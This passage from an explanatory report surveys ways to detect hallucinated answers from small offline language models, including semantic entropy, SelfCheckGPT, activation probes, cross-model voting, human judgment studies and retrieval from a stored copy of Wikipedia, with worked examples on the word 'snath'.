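1. Sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first answer in every existing group. If each implies the other, given the question, put the new answer in that group. Otherwise start a new group.
3. Estimate the probability of each meaning. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the answers in a group. A simpler version, which worked about as well, uses the group's share of the ten answers.
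4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, over the groups, and treat the answer as unreliable if it is above a chosen cutoff.

Suppose a small model gives these ten answers to "What is a snath?":

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scythe handle | "The handle of a scythe", "A scythe's handle", "It's a scythe handle", "A handle for a scythe" | 0.4 |
| Sailors' knot | "A knot used by sailors", "A sailors' knot", "It's a knot that sailors use" | 0.3 |
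| Small fish | "A small fish", "It is a little fish" | 0.2 |
| Small bird | "A small bird" | 0.1 |

With base-2 logarithms, which give the result in bits, the calculation is

semantic entropy = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1)

= 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.85 bits

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0 bits, a nine-to-one split would give 0.47, and ten different meanings would give 3.32. With a cutoff of 1 bit, the software would flag this question even if the answer on the screen was correct, because the entropy is calculated for the question as a whole and does not show which meaning is true.

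Grouping the answers by meaning is essential. All ten answers in the table are worded differently, so entropy computed over wordings would be 3.32 bits. It would still be 3.32 bits if all ten described a scythe handle in different words.

Across five question sets and six chat models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the method doesn't require a large model.

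Sampling several answers takes more time and requires a way to judge whether they mean the same thing. If an answer has 20 tokens and a laptop produces 20 tokens a second, ten more answers take ten seconds. The software then has to compare between 9 and 45 pairs of answers, checking whether each answer in a pair implies the other. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a hosted model, for these comparisons in their main results, but they also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that would run on a laptop. If the answers are short, a person can group them by meaning instead.

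The temperature also has to be high enough. At 0.1, most samples in the earlier example would agree on "knot", although the model's own probabilities were spread over several words.

In one of the published examples, some answers gave the full date on which a television service launched and others gave only the year, so the software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the question. Definitions probably cause more of these false alarms than names or dates do. For example, "a scythe's handle" doesn't imply "a scythe's curved wooden handle", so the software can count two correct definitions as a disagreement.

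Longer answers require a separate check for each claim. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a model extract the claims and write questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. The method also becomes less sensitive as an answer goes on, because once a model has made a false claim, its sampled answers tend to agree more on the next one. In Chakrabarti's long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run.

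Mudgal tested semantic entropy on models with 0.36 to 1 billion parameters, using five sampled answers per question and sending uncertain questions to a larger model. Accuracy rose by up to 50 percentage points, but each test had only 20 to 50 questions, and Mudgal gave no results for the larger model alone. Someone with room for the larger model may get better answers by asking it every question. The method used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a plain answer. It did not help Gemma 3 1B, which gave consistent wrong answers.

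### SelfCheckGPT and cheaper estimates

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, also relies on repeated sampling, but it checks a particular response instead of the question. The user generates several more responses to the same prompt, and software measures how well they support the original, for example by word overlap, by asking questions about the text, or with a model that detects contradictions. According to *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), the version that detects contradictions outperforms the others.

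In the snath example, a simplified SelfCheckGPT that counts contradictions gives a displayed answer of "a small bird" a score of 0.9, because it conflicts with nine of the ten samples. "The handle of a scythe" conflicts with six and gets 0.6. Semantic entropy is 1.85 bits whichever answer is displayed. SelfCheckGPT is therefore better suited to a paragraph that mixes sound and unsound sentences, and semantic entropy to a question with one short answer. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that SelfCheckGPT misses errors the model makes consistently, and semantic entropy has the same weakness.

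*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with much less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal numbers.

### Probes of internal activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these activations whether an answer is right. To build one, a developer has the model answer thousands of questions whose correct answers are known, saves the activations at the last token of each response, and trains the classifier to distinguish right responses from wrong ones. The probe can then score a new answer almost instantly.

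Probes are limited by their training data. Farquhar and colleagues' simple probe had an average AUROC of 0.69 and did worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on. More elaborate probes do better, but they too lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Someone who looks up farm tools one day and case law the next will often ask questions that differ from the training set. Ordinary chat apps also don't show activations, so for now probes are a tool for programmers.

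### Do right answers resemble one another more than wrong ones?

Repeated sampling can help reveal wrong answers only if correct answers agree with one another more than incorrect ones do. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues tested this in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026). They wrote 200 questions, asking about 100 recurring events in both 2020 and 2022, and had ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer each question 150 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each of the 300,000 answers as genuine, hallucinated or admitting ignorance. Human reviewers agreed with 88% of its labels in a sample of 1,000.

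A program then turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers, the coordinates of a point in a space where answers with similar meanings lie close together. Genuine answers to a question tended to lie closer to one another than hallucinated ones. But the two groups overlapped heavily, and the average distance between a genuine and a hallucinated answer was only 1.13 times the average distance within a group.

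The researchers used labelled answers to find the single direction that maximizes the distance between genuine and hallucinated answers relative to the spread within each group. Along that direction, the ratio of distance to spread rose from 1.13 to 7.26. With 384 numbers per answer and at most 150 answers per question, it is easy to find a direction that separates the labelled points, so this increase alone proves little.

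Sorting answers whose labels the program has not seen is a fairer test. The program places each new answer on the line and measures its distances to the labelled genuine answers and to the labelled hallucinated ones. It then assigns the answer to the group whose internal distances better match those measurements. When trained on two thirds of the answers to a question, it classified 87% of the rest correctly. Performance levelled off at about 50 to 60 labelled answers, and 30 were enough for most of the gain. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 90.7%. The paper reports a score above 90% for all models, but four of the ten fall below that in its own results.

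This method is useful to a researcher who has to grade thousands of answers, but not to someone looking up a fact on a laptop. The labels apply to one question and one model, so the user would have to grade at least 30 answers to "What is a snath?" before the program could grade the rest, and anyone able to do that already knows the answer.

Ricco and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from unstable retrieval of stored knowledge, not from missing knowledge. That goes further than their evidence, because they kept only questions that a model had answered correctly several times, which removed most questions about facts the model had never stored. Some correct answers may also have been luck, since a model that guesses among ten likely winners of a tournament will name the right one about 15 times in 150.

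Other results suggest that the knowledge is missing. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, had never stored most of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. Huang and colleagues found that when the chat version of Mistral 7B was confidently wrong, the first token of the correct answer was its top candidate in only 3.8% of cases and ranked below fiftieth in more than a third. Unstable retrieval is therefore a good explanation for small models' errors on facts they sometimes get right, and those are the errors that repeated sampling can catch.

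### Wrong, consistent and confident

An answer can be false even if every sample agrees with it and every token has a high probability. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these high-confidence errors delusions and reports that they persist even when the model is given evidence against them. Guo and Li's theorem on limited memory predicts such errors.

Simhi and colleagues showed that high-certainty errors occur even for facts a model has stored. They chose questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then placed some harmless text before the question. In one version, a child explains that they are working on a big school project and need help with the tricky parts. This made the models get some of the questions wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these new errors had a certainty above the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether certainty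 was measured by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy.

The chat version of Mistral 7B was again more overconfident than the base version. About 20% of the base model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was no better than the 9B version. Confident errors fell on the same questions with both kinds of added text far more often than chance would produce.

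Huang and colleagues' counts include facts the models never stored. In the three chat models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 5% to 13% of wrong answers had a mean probability of at least 95%. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to such questions, 68% of the errors repeated the same false name. When voting among ten samples had to keep at least 97% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers, it removed only 7% of the model's confident errors.

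Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared the signals on errors that vary and errors that don't. They called an error consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. The table gives the AUROC for the two smallest models they tested, averaged over science and trivia questions:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B, varying errors | Llama 3.1 8B, consistent errors | Qwen2.5 7B, varying errors | Qwen2.5 7B, consistent errors |
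|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy is excellent at detecting errors that vary between samples, but useless when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. This follows largely from the definition, since a consistent error has an entropy near zero while some correct answers vary a little. On consistent errors, its AUROC can even fall below 0.5, which means it ranks wrong answers as slightly more reliable than right ones. P(True) looks mediocre on varying errors, but it is the best signal for consistent errors that doesn't require training a classifier.

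This also helps explain why published scores for semantic entropy differ so much. Huang and colleagues report that its AUROC falls from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in chat models, but their test seems to cover only confident answers. Farquhar and colleagues also tested chat models, but on ordinary mixtures of questions, and got 0.79. TruthfulQA consists of questions about popular misconceptions, which a model will repeat every time if they appeared often in its training data. On that set, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

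Tan and colleagues found that varying errors become much rarer as models grow, while the number of consistent errors stays about the same or rises slightly. A larger model is therefore wrong less often, but a greater share of its errors will pass a consistency check.

Thinking mode has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 8B and 32B with thinking on and off, taking eight answers to each question. The table shows the chance that two wrong answers from the 8B model to the same question were identical:

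| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open-ended mathematics) | 38% | 51% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science, four options) | 65% | 77% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 60% | 75% |

The chance rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and both model sizes. When the 8B model gave its final answer a high probability, that answer was more likely to be correct with thinking off, but more likely to be wrong with thinking on. Thinking also made the models much more accurate on these tests, but none of the five measures plain factual recall. Someone who samples repeatedly to check a definition therefore has a reason to leave thinking off.

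### Asking several models

A second model may not share the first one's consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Adding a probe of a second model therefore improved detection. The second model can be small. In detecting Qwen2.5 7B's consistent errors on science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836, and adding one from Meta's Llama family raised it to 0.845.

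*Better Together* (Kletz, Mitrovic and colleagues, 2025) used five small open models and four prompts to find the exact words in a text that are factually false, then combined the models' judgments by voting. Voting gave promising results even with the smaller models, but a hand-assembled set of examples showed that the task is still hard.

Voting helps more when the models' mistakes are independent. If five models each judge a phrase correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time.

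Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 open models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies.

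The effect on a user can be large. Suppose two models each have a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of each other, and they give the same answer. The chance that this answer is right depends on how often two wrong answers coincide:

| Two wrong answers coincide | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 13% | 77% |
| 42% | 51% |

A definition can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice question has options, so the rate for definitions is probably well below 42%. The rate also depends on which two models are compared. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs on hard science questions. Among the questions that at least one model got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47%.

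The second opinion should therefore come from a different company's model, not from another size or version of the first. The two models can run one after the other, so they need extra disk space but no extra memory. If they disagree, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. If they agree, the answer is more likely to be right, but some errors are common to nearly every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of the models it tested got wrong. On six of them, 36 models chose the same wrong option, and on another all 37 did.

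## What can a reader check without an internet connection?

The best offline check is to look up the answer in a stored reference, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. Careful reading alone is a poor check, because people can barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Asking the model more questions exposes some errors but misses the ones it makes consistently. Connecting a small model to a stored library helps most with rare facts, though the model sometimes misuses the text or accepts a false assumption in the question.

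### What people notice unaided

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people can judge an answer from its wording. They showed each of 301 participants 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all hosted models. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models had answered 50% to 63% of the chosen questions correctly.

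When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about 9 words and gave no reasons. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors (AUROC was 0.54 for the long ones and 0.57 for the shortest). People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest. When participants overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had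 been right on 39% of those questions.

Participants did lower their estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure". But a reader can't count on such a warning, since two thirds of the fabricated answers in Dasu and colleagues' programming test had none.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with two possible answers. A fictional chatbot called Theta helped them and was right half the time. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer:

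| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| An explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 23% |

An explanation made people agree with the chatbot Theta more often, whether or not its answer was right. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so people would probably catch more errors on ordinary questions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports similar results from another experiment with Theta. Participants answered correctly 67% of the time when Theta was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong, and they were slightly more confident when it was wrong.

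Checking whether the numbers in an answer agree with one another can help. In one explanation, Brazil was said to have more than two thirds of South America's people, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes it about half. When explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, 30% of participants' answers were right, compared with 17% when the explanations were consistent. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

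People who say they can spot hallucinations often look for poor content, but small models seldom provide that cue. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of the participants had noticed hallucinations, and more than half of those named poor content as the main sign. Looking for it helps a reader catch a garbled answer, but not a fluent, false sentence about a sailors' knot.

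### Asking the model more questions

The easiest check is to repeat the sampling by hand, asking the same question again in a new conversation. In the same conversation, the first answer would be part of the model's input, and the model would tend to continue from it. In the earlier example, 30% of the sampled answers described a snath as a sailors' knot, so two further answers would both repeat that error only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). At a temperature of 0.1, "knot" had an 82% share, and both answers would repeat it 67% of the time, so this check needs a higher temperature.

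Agreement between answers is also poor evidence when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions about scientists that a model could get wrong even if it knew the relevant facts separately. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.53 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and SelfCheckGPT had 0.58 to 0.59. A program that compared the answers with full profiles of the scientists scored 0.72 to 0.81.

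A reader can also ask a model to judge whether an answer is true. According to *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), GPT-3.5 detected 58% of its own hallucinations when it reasoned step by step and 22% when it didn't. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six models on hallucinations from real conversations. Only two found more than half, and the best found 72%. Small models may do worse. Some also abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones when a user questions them.

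Another test is to reverse the question. If the model has said that a snath is the handle of a scythe, the reader can ask in a new conversation what the handle of a scythe is called. The answer "snath" would be fairly good evidence that the first answer was right, because a random error is unlikely to produce matching answers in both directions. A model that made up the sailors' knot would probably name a real knot if asked which knot secures a sail. A wrong answer to the reverse question proves little, since models often can't recall a stored fact in that direction. No published experiment seems to measure how many errors this check catches.

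The reader can invent a term by recombining parts of real ones, as Jung and Gonen did, and see whether the model abstains or makes up a meaning. This tests the model rather than a particular answer. Models that abstain on invented terms also tend to abstain on rare real ones, so the test is informative, but one term is not enough. A model that makes up meanings for 30% of invented terms would pass a one-term test 70% of the time but a ten-term test only 3% of the time. A model that rejects most invented terms can still guess about real ones.

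Many people test a model on facts they already know, and they may wrongly conclude from good answers that it is also reliable on facts they don't know. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on how people generalize about a model as they would about a person. They might assume, for example, that a friend who corrects everyone's grammar also writes well. A model's knowledge doesn't follow such patterns. Suppose again that a model errs on 5% of common questions and 70% of rare ones. It would answer 20 common questions in a row correctly 36% of the time, and the reader still wouldn't know how often it errs on rare ones.

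A better test uses obscure facts that the reader knows from work, a hobby or a home town. The number of questions limits what the test can show, since even 20 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

### Details to check first

A reader who can't check everything should start with the details that small models most often get wrong, including dates (even for famous subjects), people's names and rare terms. Citations from a small model are close to worthless until the reader has found the cited work.

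Doses deserve the most caution because an error can do the most harm. A dose consists of a number, a unit and a frequency, and an answer that gets any of them wrong can read as well as a correct one. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, concludes that its small model can't supply specific clinical details from its parameters and depends on retrieval for them. The leaflet in the medicine's box is a better source than any answer a model gives without retrieval.

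### Looking it up in a stored encyclopedia

Kiwix is free software that opens compressed copies of websites offline. Its archives are complete enough for serious reference use. *PIXELRAG* (2026) displayed all 7,134,778 articles, excluding redirects, from a Kiwix copy of English Wikipedia made in August 2025. The full text of Wikipedia takes up far more disk space than a small model. Kiwix also offers Wiktionary, a dictionary that suits many lookups better than Wikipedia does.

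A reader can check an answer by searching for the term in the original question and comparing the page with each detail the model gave. Searching for the model's answer is less reliable. If the model says a snath is a sailors' knot, a page about sailors' knots would confirm that such knots exist, but only a page that mentions the snath can show what a snath is. If no page mentions it, the answer is unconfirmed but not necessarily false.

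The model is still useful for finding the right page. A reader who has forgotten a word can ask for candidates and look each one up, so a wrong candidate wastes a minute but does no further harm.

### Connecting the model to the encyclopedia

Software can also let the model do the searching. LM Studio's *LocalWiki* describes a plug-in that connects a local model to Kiwix. The reader downloads an archive, starts Kiwix's server on the same computer and turns on the plug-in. When the model sends a search request, the plug-in returns the introduction of an article. The model can then request the full text or the list of references. The developer calls it a weekend project and warns against relying on it for serious work. PyPI's *llm-tools-kiwix* does much the same for people who run models from the command line.

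The model can only use a page that the search finds. Keyword search looks for the words in the question, while embedding search turns each passage into a list of numbers and looks for passages similar in meaning to the question. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, embedding search scored 0.91 with 100,000 passages and 0.74 with a million, while keyword search scored 0.59 and 0.41. Both would probably score lower on English Wikipedia, which is larger than either collection.

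Embedding search needs an index, and building one for 100,000 passages took 3 minutes on an Apple laptop and 18 minutes on a basic laptop. Ente's *Ensu Knowledge Packs* offers ready-made indexes so users can skip that wait, including one for the openings of Simple English Wikipedia articles.

Searches of Wikipedia often miss the needed information, even on research hardware. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2025), the first five passages contained it for only about 69% of the questions in two well-known sets. A model can search again, but that takes time. In *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026), Qwen3.5 9B could search an offline Wikipedia any number of times. It averaged 15 seconds and about 24,000 tokens on simple questions, and 54 seconds and more than 100,000 tokens on questions that link several facts. A laptop would probably be slower.

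### How much retrieval helps a small model

Retrieval helps most when the model lacks the fact and the retrieved text states it plainly. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), small models without retrieval missed 84% of a set of PopQA facts. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters answered about 99% when they could search a tidy index of single sentences. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on specialist questions about nuclear fusion. Retrieval raised Gemma 4's score from 34.7 to about 49, but it raised the score of GPT-5.4, a much larger hosted model, only from 63.2 to about 64.

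In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash gave a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 32B access to Wikidata. On 80 questions that combine several facts, the share of factual answers rose from 39% to between 75% and 78% according to two automated graders, and from 33% to 60% according to a third. The model ran locally, but the searches went over the internet.

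Training a small model to use its library can also teach it to decline questions. *Beyond the Document* (2026) describes an offline model with 0.8 billion parameters, trained to use a package of prepared knowledge. The model succeeded on 69% of the questions, compared with 20% without the package and training. Wrong or unauthorized answers fell from 56% to 3%. However, nearly half of its successes were correct refusals, and it answered only 54% of the questions that had an answer.

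The benefit is much less clear for health questions. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) tested an Android assistant for pregnant women and new mothers that runs Gemma 4 E2B on the phone. They compared 74 answers written using passages from a local library with 74 written without them. The passages improved 11 answers, left 52 about as good and made 4 worse. Another 7 answers got lower ratings, but there was no clear sign that the passages were the cause. Clinicians had given the model's answers an average of 3.8 out of 4 in a larger test, so there was little room for improvement.

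In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), retrieval often lowered the accuracy of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical exam questions. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%. *MAM-AI* also reports no average gain from retrieval, but the developers kept it because it ties each claim to a passage that a nurse can read. This helps a reader who checks the passage, even if the answers are no better.

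*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. Pandey gave models passages that contained the words of the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without the passages, and it got 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference.

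These figures probably make small models look worse than they are. A passage qualified if the answer's words appeared anywhere in it, so a text that only mentions Denmark could count as evidence about the location of Jutland. The scoring also required an exact match, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong because the expected answer was "Canberra". Pandey estimates that looser scoring would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' results, only 0.7% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers matched the expected wording exactly, but 56% contained it, close to the 60% for a hosted model.

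In other tests, small models could also use a good passage. In *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026), models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters answered 64% to 82% of PopQA questions when given supporting text. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that a passage containing the answer roughly doubled small models' accuracy on one set of questions. Pandey's results more likely mean that small models are easily distracted by text that doesn't clearly answer the question, which is a good reason to give them one relevant page instead of five doubtful ones.

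### False premises and other remaining errors

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs several checks on answers from a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answers from memory and rates its own claims. If the rating is too low, the program searches trusted websites and then the wider web, discards irrelevant pages and has the model write a new answer. It then compares each claim with the pages and returns an apology if it can't find enough support. The searches need a connection, but the same steps could run on a locally stored library.

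A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the checked answers with Llama's plain answers. It rated the checked answer better on 84% of the questions about who held a post between certain dates, 78% of those about global statistics, and only 50% of those about general knowledge, where there were many ties. These results fit the advice to check dates and figures first.

In about 14 of the 65 cases where the judge preferred the plain answer, the program had accepted a false premise. One question assumed that the footballer Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup. The search returned pages about Argentina's victory in 2022, which was his first, but the program confirmed a second title. The pages were accurate and relevant, so checking their quality could not have prevented the error. The same tendency to accept false premises leads models to define terms that don't exist.

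A reader can avoid some of these errors by removing the assumption from the question. For example, "Which World Cups has Messi won?" doesn't imply that he has won a second one. When a term seems doubtful, asking whether it exists before asking what it means may help.

Irrelevant text misled the model in about nine cases, and the model misread a table or list in about four. Even after the checks, the retrieved pages didn't support 14% to 21% of the claims in most of the tests. Alsayyed and colleagues found that only 54 of 79 answers were faithful to the retrieved data. A reader should open the page behind an important answer, but many people don't. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't.

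### How many wrong answers get past a check?

The value of a check depends on how many of the model's answers were wrong to begin with. Let *R* be the number of right answers and *W* the number of wrong ones. If a check catches a share *c* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *f* of the right ones, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = *W*(1 − *c*) / [*W*(1 − *c*) + *R*(1 − *f*)]

On 1,000 hard questions, Qwen3.5 4B gives 128 right answers and 698 wrong ones. Suppose a check catches 60% of the errors, about the share GPT-3.5 caught in its own answers, and rejects 10% of the right answers. It would accept 698 × 0.4 = 279 wrong answers and 128 × 0.9 = 115 right ones, so 71% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

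The table compares this with other checks. The second row uses the results for explained answers in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment. The rates in the last three rows are assumptions:

| Check | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 698 | 128 | 85% |
| Reading the explanation | 17% | 22% | 578 | 100 | 85% |
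| One moderate check | 60% | 10% | 279 | 115 | 71% |
| Two independent moderate checks | 84% | 19% | 112 | 104 | 52% |
| Accepting only what a stored page confirms | 98% | 30% | 14 | 90 | 13% |

The fourth row understates the number of wrong answers accepted, because asking again and asking the model to judge its answer tend to miss the same consistent errors. With real checks, the reader would accept between 112 and 279 wrong answers. A single check that rejects 10% of the right answers would have to catch 98% of the errors for nine in ten accepted answers to be right.

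With a model that guesses less, the same moderate check leaves a much smaller share of wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B gives about 71 right and 66 wrong answers to 1,000 hard questions. The check would accept 64 of the right answers and 26 of the wrong ones, so 29% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The share would be even lower for easier questions. In the earlier example, where six in ten questions are common, 310 of 1,000 everyday lookups get a wrong answer and the rest get a right one. After the check, 17% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

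When the stored page contradicts the model, the reader usually also learns the right answer, whereas the other checks only give a reason to doubt the model's answer.
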